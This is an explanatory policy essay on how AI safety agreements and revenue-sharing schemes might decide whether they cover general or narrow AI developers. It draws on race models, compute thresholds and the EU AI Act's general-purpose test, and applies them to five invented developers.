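# Which AI Developers and Applications Should Safety Agreements and Revenue-Sharing Schemes Cover?

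## What the schemes are, and what separates general from narrow AI

Safety agreements and revenue-sharing schemes would both put special obligations on some developers of artificial intelligence (AI). A safety agreement is an arrangement among companies or states that limits, monitors or paces the development of dangerous AI. A revenue-sharing scheme gives the public or other parties part of the income, profits or ownership of AI developers.

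*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a safety agreement in the form of a draft treaty. States would ban the largest AI training runs so that nobody builds an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn et al., 2019) proposes a revenue-sharing scheme in which AI firms promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits they earn. The bill that Bernie Sanders's Senate office announced in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026) would instead transfer ownership, by taking half the stock of the largest American AI companies, once, for a public fund.

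Each of these ideas needs a rule for who it covers. The draft treaty's rule is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The Sanders bill uses revenue and, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, covers companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics. A company can easily fall under one of these rules but not the other. Both rules reflect a choice about which sort of AI the drafter is worried about or hopes to collect from, and that choice is usually described as one between general and narrow AI.

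### General and narrow systems

A general system is an AI model or system that can competently do a wide range of tasks. For example, the same chat model can write a letter, fix a computer program and plan a trip, without needing a separate model for each task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, defines "general-purpose AI" in nearly the same way, by the variety of tasks it performs.

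A narrow system does one task or a small family of related tasks, however well it does them. One example is a model that only predicts protein structures. A biologist enters a protein's sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of its chain, and the model returns the three-dimensional shape into which the chain folds. The model may do this better than any human expert, but it cannot draft a letter or even accept a request for one.

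Sources disagree about whether the protein example is narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's predictor of biological structures, as general-purpose AI because developers can adapt such models to predict how proteins interact, find where a small molecule binds, and design certain short proteins. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, classes AlphaFold as a specialised model. It puts specialised models in a separate category from protein language models, which learn from biological sequences, can generate new ones, and at the top end use about ten times more computation. On the definition above, AlphaFold counts as narrow because its tasks all belong to one small family. But a contract that used "general-purpose" without defining it would leave both readings open, and a drug company's lawyers would argue for the one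 that suited their client.

The distinction between a narrow application and a narrow system causes more trouble in practice. A narrow application is a product for one use, and it may run on a narrow system or a general one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's general model. The chatbot mostly answers questions about late parcels, although the model it runs on can also write code.

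Two tools that help radiologists read scans can be built differently. One developer trains a model only on scans, while another takes a general model and trains it further on a large collection of radiological images. A hospital might not be able to tell the products apart. A rule based on use would treat them alike, but a rule based on the type of model would classify the first as narrow and the second as general. The second tool also involves two companies, the one that trained the general model and the one that adapted it, so the rule's drafter has to decide which of them must meet the safety obligations or share revenue.

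Developers often build on each other's models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* catalogued 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found that 253, about one in five, started from an existing model. The most common starting point was ESM-2, a protein language model, with 58 models built on it. So even within biology, many narrow tools are adapted from broader models.

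### Training, FLOP and compute thresholds

Many coverage rules, especially those in safety agreements, refer to how a developer trained its model. A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train it, the developer feeds it data, and software adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. The first and usually largest stage is pre-training. For a leading general model, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a model with broad abilities.

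Post-training is further training of an already trained model, often to specialise it. The developer might show the model worked examples from law or medicine, or reward it for answers that people prefer. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) reported that post-training usually took around 1% as much computation as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model whose post-training took twice as much computation as its pre-training. They also cited estimates that such improvements can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. By late 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that the cost of post-training was becoming comparable to that of pre-training, so a drafter who ignores post-training because it is small is relying on outdated figures.

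Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. FLOP here always means the total number of operations, not the speed of a chip. The total is the speed of each chip multiplied by the number of chips and the time they run. It is usually written as a power of ten, so 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Transformer equates 10^27 FLOP with running a standard laptop for 30 million years. The largest known training run, for xAI's chat model Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, equivalent to running that laptop for 15 million years.

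A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in FLOP, above which a rule applies. The rule may forbid the training or only require a licence, monitoring or a report. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. The four that name a threshold would prohibit training at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The frontier, meaning the most capable general systems at a given time, also moves. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier would be 25 times below it after two years.

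A threshold based on training computation is attractive because it is easy to apply. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate the amount of computation before training starts, that outsiders such as the owners of the chips can check it without seeing trade secrets, and that small developers mostly stay below the threshold because large runs cost so much. They also caution that computation is an imprecise guide to risk. More computation tends to reduce a model's errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but each of these relationships is loose, and the overall relationship between computation and risk is looser still. They would therefore use thresholds only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

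A second weakness of compute thresholds matters more for the choice between general and narrow AI, because they measure size rather than breadth. The two have gone together so far because narrow models have mostly been small. Among biology models with reported training compute, Epoch AI found training runs between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP, with the largest using about a hundredth of the compute of frontier runs. A high threshold would exclude those models, but it would cover a very large narrow model if someone trained one.

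### Three possible answers

A scheme can cover general systems only, narrow systems only, or both.

Covering only general systems keeps attention on a small number of large developers. The draft treaty leans this way. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Summary* says the treaty permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. The main worry is that this approach would leave out narrow systems that are dangerous or very profitable. Biology is the standard example, since some biology models could help someone design a pathogen or a toxin. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 95% of the frontier language models it looked at and in 1.4% of the other biology models. That gap somewhat overstates the danger, because many of those biology models probably need no safeguards. Epoch AI also did not assess whether the existing safeguards work.

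A scheme that covers only narrow systems has the opposite problem, because it leaves out the developers whose work prompted most of these proposals. A company could also easily leave the scheme by replacing its narrow model with a general one that does the same job.

Covering both closes these gaps but brings in many people who pose little risk and earn little money. Universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biology models, so a rule with no lower limit would subject hundreds of academic groups to inspections or bills. Each extra party adds to the cost of oversight. Heim and Koessler make a related point about thresholds, that including less well-resourced developers makes requirements more burdensome and oversight more expensive. Drafters can reduce this problem with an exemption, which excludes a named activity from the rule, or with lighter duties for small developers,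 but the argument then shifts to how those clauses are worded.

Hardly anyone proposes limiting a whole scheme to narrow AI, because the schemes are mainly meant to address the effects of general AI. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, which is general by definition. O'Keefe and colleagues target profits that a firm could not earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs" in AI. A better protein predictor might conceivably produce profits on that scale, but most people who worry about a few companies owning the future economy don't have that kind of system in mind.

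Rules written for a problem in one sector can cover narrow AI. Heim and Koessler argue that the risk of discrimination in hiring, education or public services calls for rules on the application, and that the amount of training computation is usually the wrong test for whether those rules should apply. For revenue sharing, countries created the Cali Fund under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity in 2024, asking companies that profit from genetic data to share the proceeds with biodiversity-rich countries and local communities. *From Global Biodiversity Commitments to Local Action* (Makowska-Curran, 2026) gives the rate as 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenues. The fund covers companies based on their use of genetic data and doesn't distinguish between general and narrow AI, so it includes companies that train narrow biology models on such data as well as makers of vaccines or skin cream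 that use the data without any AI.

The Cali Fund's early record is poor. Makowska-Curran describes the fund as requiring companies to pay, but Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund for nature still empty as emails show industry hesitation* reports that countries agreed only that certain companies "should" contribute, with no legal obligation. The first contribution came nine months after the launch, from the British start-up TierraViva AI, and was $1,000, according to Carbon Brief's *'Cali Fund' aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*. Drafters can probably learn more from this record about voluntary payment than about sector-specific coverage, because a company that can decline to pay has little reason to argue about whether the rule covers it.

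### Five invented developers

Coverage rules are hard to judge in the abstract because most sound reasonable until they are applied to a particular company. Later sections test the rules on the five invented developers below.

| Developer | What it makes | Training compute (FLOP) | Yearly sales | Yearly profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General lab | General models; the figure is for its largest | 5×10^26 | $40 billion, from AI | Operating loss of $2 billion |
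| Drug designer | A protein model | 2×10^24 | $600 million | Profit of $150 million |
| Robot maker | Warehouse robots and the models that run them | 5×10^22 | $3 billion | Profit of $300 million |
| Legal-assistant firm | A legal assistant, made by post-training the General lab's model | 5×10^21, post-training only | $400 million | Profit of $20 million |
| Conglomerate | A general model, plus chips, cloud computing and advertising | 3×10^26 | $400 billion, of which AI $60 billion | Profit of $130 billion |

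The sizes are realistic. The General lab's largest run matches the estimate for Grok 4, and the Drug designer's is just above the range Epoch AI found for biology models.

The General lab has the most training compute of the five and the lowest profit, since it makes none. The Conglomerate's $130 billion comes from all its businesses, and its accounts do not show how much came from AI. The Legal-assistant firm sells a narrow application that runs on a general system. Its 5×10^21 FLOP covers only the firm's own post-training, and the General lab used 100,000 times as much compute to train the underlying model.

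## Deciding whom the scheme must reach to achieve its purpose

A safety agreement has to reach every developer that could cause the harm its drafters fear, including any that could catch up and cause it while the others hold back. A revenue-sharing scheme has to reach whoever earns the gains its drafters want to share, and these can be quite different companies.

Suppose the safety agreement is there to stop a race towards dangerous general AI, and the revenue scheme takes 20% of each company's total profit. For the five invented developers, that gives:

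| Developer | Does the safety agreement need it? | Yearly payment at 20% of profit |
|---|---|---|
| General lab | Yes | Nothing, since it makes a loss |
| Conglomerate | Yes | $26 billion |
| Robot maker | No | $60 million |
| Drug designer | No, unless the agreement also covers biological risks | $30 million |
| Legal-assistant firm | No, provided the General lab is in | $4 million |

The Conglomerate pays more than 99% of the money, and the three narrow developers together pay $94 million. Whether a developer is general or narrow strongly affects the safety column but hardly changes the payment column, which depends almost entirely on the size of the developer's profit.

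### Who counts as a competitor in a race

The usual argument for a safety agreement is that developers racing each other skip precautions that each would take if it had no competitors. Game theorists have built simple models of such races, and they have to specify who is racing in each model, just as anyone drafting an agreement has to decide which developers are in the race.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1,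 a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

In the version where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams cut safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, they choose full safety.

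When enmity (*e*) and μ both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level (*s*) of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but the risk with five teams is still 60%.

More teams also mean more danger when every team knows the others' capabilities. Extra teams can make the race slightly safer only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, the formulas give a 4.7% risk for two teams and 4.0% for five, because only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

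The important assumption for coverage is that every team in the model could win. Hundreds of university groups train protein models but could not win in this sense, so adding them to the agreement would change nothing. Leaving out a team that could win would increase the risk. Armstrong and colleagues did not work out partial coverage, but it can be calculated from their assumptions. If there are two teams, *e* and μ both equal 1, and the agreement binds only one team to full safety, the other does best with a safety level of about 0.82. That unbound team wins two times in three, and the risk of disaster is about 12%, compared with 50% under no agreement and zero if both are bound. Covering half the field therefore brings about three-quarters of the benefit, because the unbound team no longer has to beat a rival that cuts corners.

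That result looks fragile, since it leaves only one free team. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three labs, each choosing how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going faster improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety research before the dangerous stages. In the baseline, each lab spends half its computing power on capabilities, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that binds all three labs to the pace that is best for them jointly cuts the risk to 6%. If only one lab adopts that pace, the other two reduce their spending on capabilities from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would.

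These numbers are not a forecast, because Gan chose the inputs for illustration and the 75% comes from another group's scenario. The direction of Gan's result is more believable than its size. Two uncovered labs can still race each other, which probably explains much of the gap between Gan's result and the two-team calculation above.

Adding a rival to the agreement may also achieve little if nobody can observe what it is doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When that risk is high relative to the profit from further progress, each firm wants to stop only if the other stops too. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends at a definite point. If detection is slow enough, both firms can end up racing for ever, which makes disaster certain.

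### When sharing profits also makes the race safer

The two columns of the table differ less if a revenue scheme also has a safety purpose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a profit donation to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. The winner gives away a share τ of its prize. Firms may dislike the causes that receive the money, so the model includes a second kind of enmity, "donation enmity", which runs from 0 (a donated dollar is as good as a kept one) to 1 (a donated dollar is as bad as a disaster).

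The donation narrows the gap between winning and losing. A firm loses less when half the prize goes to causes it cares about than when a rival keeps everything. Bova and colleagues showed that the firms then behave as if their enmity had been multiplied by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*), where τ is the share the winner gives away and *d* is donation enmity. If *d* is 0.4 and the winner gives away half, firms with an enmity of 0.5 behave as if it were 0.31 and take more care. If the winner gives away everything, the incentive to cut corners disappears.

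If the firms see no value in money that goes to a public fund, *d* equals 1 and the multiplier is 1 for any donation short of the whole prize. Such a donation does not slow the race at all in this model, however fair it may be on other grounds.

Firms join when they expect to do better with the clause than without it. In the main example, with two firms, μ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, each firm expects a payoff of about 0.58 from the unregulated race. A clause that gives away the whole prize guarantees safety and is worth 1 − *d*, where *d* is the donation enmity, so both firms gain from it if *d* is below about 0.4. With five firms, the same formulas give an expected payoff from racing of about 0.33, and firms would accept a *d* of up to 0.67. Joining becomes more attractive as the danger rises because the firms are giving up a prize that they would probably not have lived to enjoy, or would have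 lost to someone else.

This model assumes full coverage, since the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. No firm has to go first or donate alone, but any competitor can block the scheme by refusing. Bova and colleagues also assume that no firm can earn windfall profits without risking disaster, so their analysis doesn't cover a drug company that becomes enormously profitable from a harmless protein model. A donation from such a company might be welcome, but it would not make anybody safer.

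They also conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead. Their formulas support this less well than the wording suggests. A leader with a big enough lead would take full precautions anyway, so the clause brings it no extra safety and makes it give up part of the prize. In the two-firm example, a lead that large occurs in 56% of random draws. With five firms it occurs in 24%, so danger does keep firms in the agreement to some extent. But the firm most likely to want to leave is also the one most likely to earn the windfall. A scheme that depends on that firm's money should probably make withdrawal difficult before anyone knows which firm it is.

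Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, took a more pessimistic view of danger as a motive. In Tan's two-player race to deploy human-level general AI, a catastrophe harms the loser as much as the winner, so its size doesn't affect the choice between going first and waiting. This is compatible with the result on joining, because a firm can be unwilling to slow down alone and still be glad to sign an agreement that binds everyone. Tan found that either heavy liability for the firm that deploys or enough sharing of the prize would remove the incentive to deploy at a loss. Tan's result about danger depends on waiting giving no protection, whereas in Gan's model each lab that slows down removes some of the hazard.

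Judging by Gan's figures, it also matters which profits the scheme takes. When the winner's prize falls from a half to a quarter of the labs' combined value, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. A flat 20% levy on everything the labs are worth would not lower the risk, because it would shrink the rewards for winning and losing in the same proportion.

The General lab in the table owes nothing this year, but hopes of future profit already drive how fast it develops AI. A revenue scheme meant to calm the race therefore has to sign the lab up while it is still making losses.

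### Separate races for separate kinds of AI

Most of these models contain a single race, which fits general AI better than it fits a field like radiology. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race for supremacy in any one domain and varies its length. Developers who skip precautions move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. In a short race, the final prize outweighs the income from products along the way, which matters more in a long race.

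For short races, researchers found three zones of risk. When skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, developers are careful without any rule if the chance of a setback is above 78%. Below 33%, they do better on average by taking the risk. In between, they would all be better off if everyone were careful, but competition pushes them to skip precautions, and this is where a rule helps. The middle zone grows with the number of competitors. In long races, the chance of being found out matters more than speed.

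On this account, a drafter should ask which race a developer is in before asking how broad its model is. The Drug designer may face a short, risky race of its own. If so, it needs a rule for that race, which may differ from the rule for the General lab. Tan mentions autonomous weapons and synthetic biology as other fields that may have the same winner-takes-all structure and shared risk of catastrophe.

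I would not apply the other half of the result, that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' own payoffs. Their calculation leaves out harm to other people, such as patients harmed by a carelessly built diagnostic tool.

They also concede that general AI may require solutions to several subproblems, each with its own race, and that their model leaves this out. This matters for any exemption because a narrow project can contribute to a general one and help pay for it. A lab with a 10% chance of a general breakthrough worth 100 would spend up to 10 on the attempt. If the same research also had a 50% chance of producing a narrow product worth 20, the lab would spend up to 20. Exempting all narrow products would leave that second incentive in place for a company that is competing to build general AI.

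### Where the money goes when coverage is partial

Any scheme that covers only some projects gives investors a reason to move to the others. Let *V* be the value of a covered project to an investor, *W* the value of an uncovered one, and *t* the share of value that the scheme takes. The investor leaves the covered project when *W* is greater than *V*(1 − *t*).

Suppose *V* = 10, *W* = 8.5 and *t* = 20%. The covered project is worth more, but it leaves the investor with 8 after sharing, so the investor picks the project worth 8.5. The investor gains 0.5, and the scheme collects nothing instead of 2. Their combined loss is 1.5, the difference in value between the two projects.

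The investor would have stayed if the rate had been below 15%. Covering both projects at 20% would also have worked, because the choice would have been between 8 and 6.8. A scheme that takes a share only of extremely large profits, as the Windfall Clause does, has a weaker effect than one that takes the same share of all profits. If only half of the 10 came from outcomes that trigger a payment, a 20% rate would cost the investor 1, leaving 9, and the investor would stay.

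O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem for the Windfall Clause, where investors might prefer companies that had not signed. They suggested paying in shares instead of cash. This seems unlikely to help much, because investors value a company by the profits they expect to receive from it, and a fifth of those profits is worth the same whether the company pays it in cash or shares.

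The same arithmetic applies to safety duties, with the cost of compliance in place of the payment, but some people want these duties to shift money from one kind of system to another. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, argued that general systems could be the most dangerous if misused and that their harms are the most uncertain. Stricter oversight of them, he said, would usefully encourage developers to build specialised ones. He added that most uses in business, science and medicine call for a specialised system anyway, and that a general model cut down to one subject becomes "much more innocuous".

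In the example, Bengio is right if the shift to the uncovered project reduces expected harm by more than it reduces value. Moving from the general project to the narrow, uncovered one loses 1.5 in value. If the general project would also have imposed an expected harm of 3 on other people, and the narrow one imposes none, society gains 1.5 overall. A drafter who believes that frontier training carries even a small chance of catastrophe will usually find that the shift is worthwhile.

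But this works only if the uncovered project is less dangerous. Suppose the General lab trains another general model, sells it only to law firms and calls it a legal system. The money and engineers have moved to a project labelled narrow, but the model is as dangerous as a covered one, and the scheme neither collects payment from it nor oversees it. Bengio's point about cut-down models applies here only if the developer has actually removed the model's other abilities, and restricting what customers may ask for does not remove them.

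Some theory supports the idea that burdens on general developers help specialists. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) considers rules on how open a general model must be. Under some assumptions, a stricter threshold lowers the general developer's payoff, raises the specialist's and leads the specialist to invest more. Under others, both gain. But the paper's specialist adapts the general developer's system, so its growth increases demand for general AI, whereas Bengio hopes specialized AI will replace it.

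*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) also models a general producer and specialists who build on its technology, with a separate minimum level of safety investment for each. Because the two sides share revenue, a duty on one can affect what the other earns and invests. A levy on the General lab would affect the Legal-assistant firm through the price it pays for the model, even if the scheme did not cover legal assistants.

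I suspect the shift toward exempt projects does good in safety agreements with a decent test for what counts as narrow, but does harm in revenue schemes, where moving money to an exempt project loses the payment and brings no benefit to offset it.

### Getting a developer wrong

A drafter who wrongly includes a developer creates unnecessary inspections and paperwork, and may prevent useful products from being made. Wrongly leaving a developer out may allow harm that a safety agreement might have prevented, or deprive a revenue-sharing scheme of the developer's payments.

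Suppose that covering one more developer under a safety agreement costs $2 million a year, and that leaving it out creates a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, so the agreement should include the developer. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected damage is $1 million a year, and the agreement should leave the developer out. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a factor of ten, so two reasonable people can do this calculation and disagree indefinitely about whether to include the Drug designer.

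The sum also counts each developer separately, which understates the effect of leaving one out when developers are racing. The others may refuse to hold back while a serious rival is not bound by the scheme, so omitting one developer can mean that none of them holds back. The effect is much smaller if the omitted developer could never have competed.

Mistakes in a revenue scheme are less serious and easier to measure in dollars. At 20% of profit, leaving out the Legal-assistant firm loses $4 million a year, so the scheme should leave it out if auditing the firm and resolving disputes with its accountants would cost $5 million a year. Leaving out the Conglomerate loses $26 billion. These losses grow if investment shifts to exempt companies, but the drafter can watch for that and widen the scheme later, perhaps with back payments.

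The parties to a safety agreement may not get the chance to correct it after a catastrophe. When it is unclear whether the agreement should cover a developer, it therefore makes sense to ask for something easy to provide, such as a yearly report of the developer's largest training runs and what the resulting models can do. A harmless company would spend a few days on the report, and the other parties would get some warning if the company turned out to be in the AI race.

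## Testing whether a system is general or narrow

An agreement that treats general and narrow AI differently needs a test that gives developers and inspectors the same result. They could look at how much computation went into training the model, what kind of output it produces, how many different things it does well, or what its developer says it is for. Computation and output type are quick to check, while measuring how many things a model does well takes more work. A statement of purpose is easy to read, but a developer can quickly write one to suit whatever rule is in force.

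The European Union (EU) has a detailed legal test in its AI Act, which defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition applies however the developer sells the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

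The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change its definition of general-purpose models. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* has the original wording. The changes to the article on definitions were a rewording of "safety component" and the addition of two categories of company size. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the amendment does not suspend or delay the duties of developers of general-purpose models.

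The definition gives no number for "significant" or "wide". The Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, suggest that models with at least a billion parameters should count if they learned from a large amount of data through self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data, such as the next word in a sentence. Developers could still be unsure whether their model counts, so the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, published a more practical test.

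### Training compute and kind of output

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is that it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language (as text or speech) or images or video from text. The Commission counts computer code as text. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, still gave 10^23 FLOP as the threshold in July 2026.

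The Commission chose training compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes about 1.3×10^23 FLOP, just over the threshold.

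To set the threshold, the European Commission estimated the compute used to train eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5×10^22 to 6.5×10^23 FLOP. The largest model, with 3.8 billion parameters, was the only one clearly below the threshold, because it was trained on relatively little data. The smallest, with 600 million, was above it. The recital's rough guide of a billion parameters would classify both models the opposite way.

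Developers may use any estimate they believe is accurate to within 30%. A model honestly reported at 8×10^22 FLOP could therefore have taken slightly more than 10^23. This hardly matters for a very large model, but it makes the threshold a poor trigger for a severe penalty.

In the working paper for its spring 2025 consultation, the Commission proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, the Commission also proposed a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a model over the threshold would count as general-purpose unless someone showed otherwise. The final version has only an "indicative criterion". Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* concluded that fewer models would be presumed to qualify.

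The European Commission explained the change in a footnote. Its earlier list of examples had included several models below 10^23 FLOP, but it judged them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover because academic groups and other non-commercial bodies had trained them purely for research. That is a reasonable ground for leaving them out, but it is unrelated to how general they were. The Commission adjusted a test of generality to change who had to comply, and other drafters will be tempted to do the same. Leaving the test alone and writing an exemption for academic research would be cleaner.

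Even at the higher figure, the compute part of the test covers many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be above it.

The output part narrows this down. The European Commission argues that a model able to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It concedes that image and video generators usually do less, but includes them because they can produce such varied pictures. Including them looks doubtful for a safety agreement about superintelligence, because a model that can draw anything but cannot plan or write a program is far from posing the danger the agreement is meant to prevent.

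### Exceptions above and below the threshold

In exceptional cases, the criterion does not settle whether a model is general-purpose. A model that meets it does not qualify if it lacks significant generality or cannot do a wide range of tasks well, and a model that fails it still qualifies if it has both the generality and the range of abilities. The European Commission gives a series of examples, nearly all of them specialised models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

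A model that only transcribes speech produces text and exceeds the threshold, so it meets the criterion for general-purpose models, but the Commission excludes it because transcription is a narrow set of tasks. It also excludes models that read text aloud, repair damaged pictures or compose songs from written prompts, for the same reason. Models that play chess or video games, or that forecast the weather, don't meet the criterion because they generate neither language nor pictures from text.

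The Commission's image-upscaling example is slightly odd. An upscaler turns a blurry picture into a sharper one, so it does not obviously turn text into images, yet the Commission treats it as meeting that criterion before excluding it as narrow. Excluding it is right either way, but if the Commission can read its own wording this loosely, the parties to a treaty will disagree about theirs.

Each of these exclusions depends on what else the model can do. The transcription model, for example, is outside the rules only if transcription, or something close to it, is all it can do competently. A model is not excluded just because it was trained "specifically for" a task. The European Commission had already noted in a question-and-answer document that a model can be especially good at one task and still be general.

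The exception for models below the threshold matters more for safety. A developer can build a capable small model through distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger one. The European Commission does not require the developer to count the compute used to train the larger model. The small model could therefore have broad abilities and a low FLOP count, and only the exception would bring it under the rules.

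The guidelines are also not binding. The European Commission explains on its question page that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and since 2 August 2026 that enforcement has included fines. A developer relying on an exception therefore depends on the Commission, and perhaps later a court, agreeing with its view of what its model can do.

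### The five developers under the European test

Assuming that all five sell in the EU, the criterion gives these results:

| Developer | More than 10^23 FLOP? | Language, or images or video from text? | Provider of a general-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General lab | Yes, 5,000 times the threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Conglomerate | Yes, 3,000 times the threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Drug designer | Yes, 20 times the threshold | No, protein structures | No |
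| Robot maker | No, half the threshold | No, robot movements | No |
| Legal-assistant firm | No, its own post-training is a twentieth of the threshold | Yes | No |

The General lab and the Conglomerate also exceed 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that level poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to test it for dangers, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

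A test based on compute alone would have covered the Drug designer, which is excluded only because of the kind of output it produces. A regulator could still try to include it under the exception for unusually broad models. That argument has some support, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose. A dispute could also arise if the company built a model that writes new protein sequences, because scientists record these as strings of letters. But the Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate and to reason about many subjects, which they cannot do with protein sequences.

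The robot maker clearly falls outside the criterion for now. If it trained a new model with three times as much compute, and the robots could answer workers' questions aloud, the model would meet both parts of the criterion. The company would then have to argue that the model could talk competently only about shelves and parcels.

The Legal-assistant firm's product runs on a general-purpose model, but the General lab is that model's provider. The firm would become the provider only if its own training used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model, or about 1.7×10^26 FLOP.

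Returning to the working paper's threshold of 10^22 would not change any of the five results. The Robot maker would meet the compute criterion but still fail the one on output. If the European test were used as a filter for the revenue scheme in the previous section, it would exempt the three narrow developers and reduce the money collected by less than 1%. The test works well on these examples largely because the two general developers are thousands of times over the threshold. Cases closer to the threshold depend on the exceptions, which require someone to measure what a model can do.

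### Measuring breadth of ability

Researchers have developed measures of breadth mainly to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. An early scheme, *Levels of AGI* (2023) by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts systems into a grid. One column is for narrow systems, which handle a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and the other is for general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows rank performance against people. "Competent", for instance, means at least as good as the median skilled adult, and "superhuman" means better than everyone.

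Morris and colleagues rated AI systems on a grid, with rows for skill and columns for narrow and general systems. They put AlphaFold in the top row of the narrow column and the 2023 version of ChatGPT in the "emerging" row of the general column, near the bottom. Those ratings are now dated, but the grid is still useful to people drafting agreements because it separates breadth from skill. It cannot serve as a legal test, because a general system must reach a given level on "most" cognitive tasks and the paper does not list those tasks.

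*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models with a well-educated adult in ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

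These scores measure how close a system comes to a human-like range of abilities, not whether it is general or narrow. GPT-4 could write letters, explain tax rules and fix programs, so it was general in the ordinary sense and under the European test. But a pass mark of 50%, which might seem a natural choice, would have classed it as narrow. A coverage rule using these scores would need a much lower mark, chosen to separate models like GPT-4 from models that can only predict protein structures or transcribe speech.

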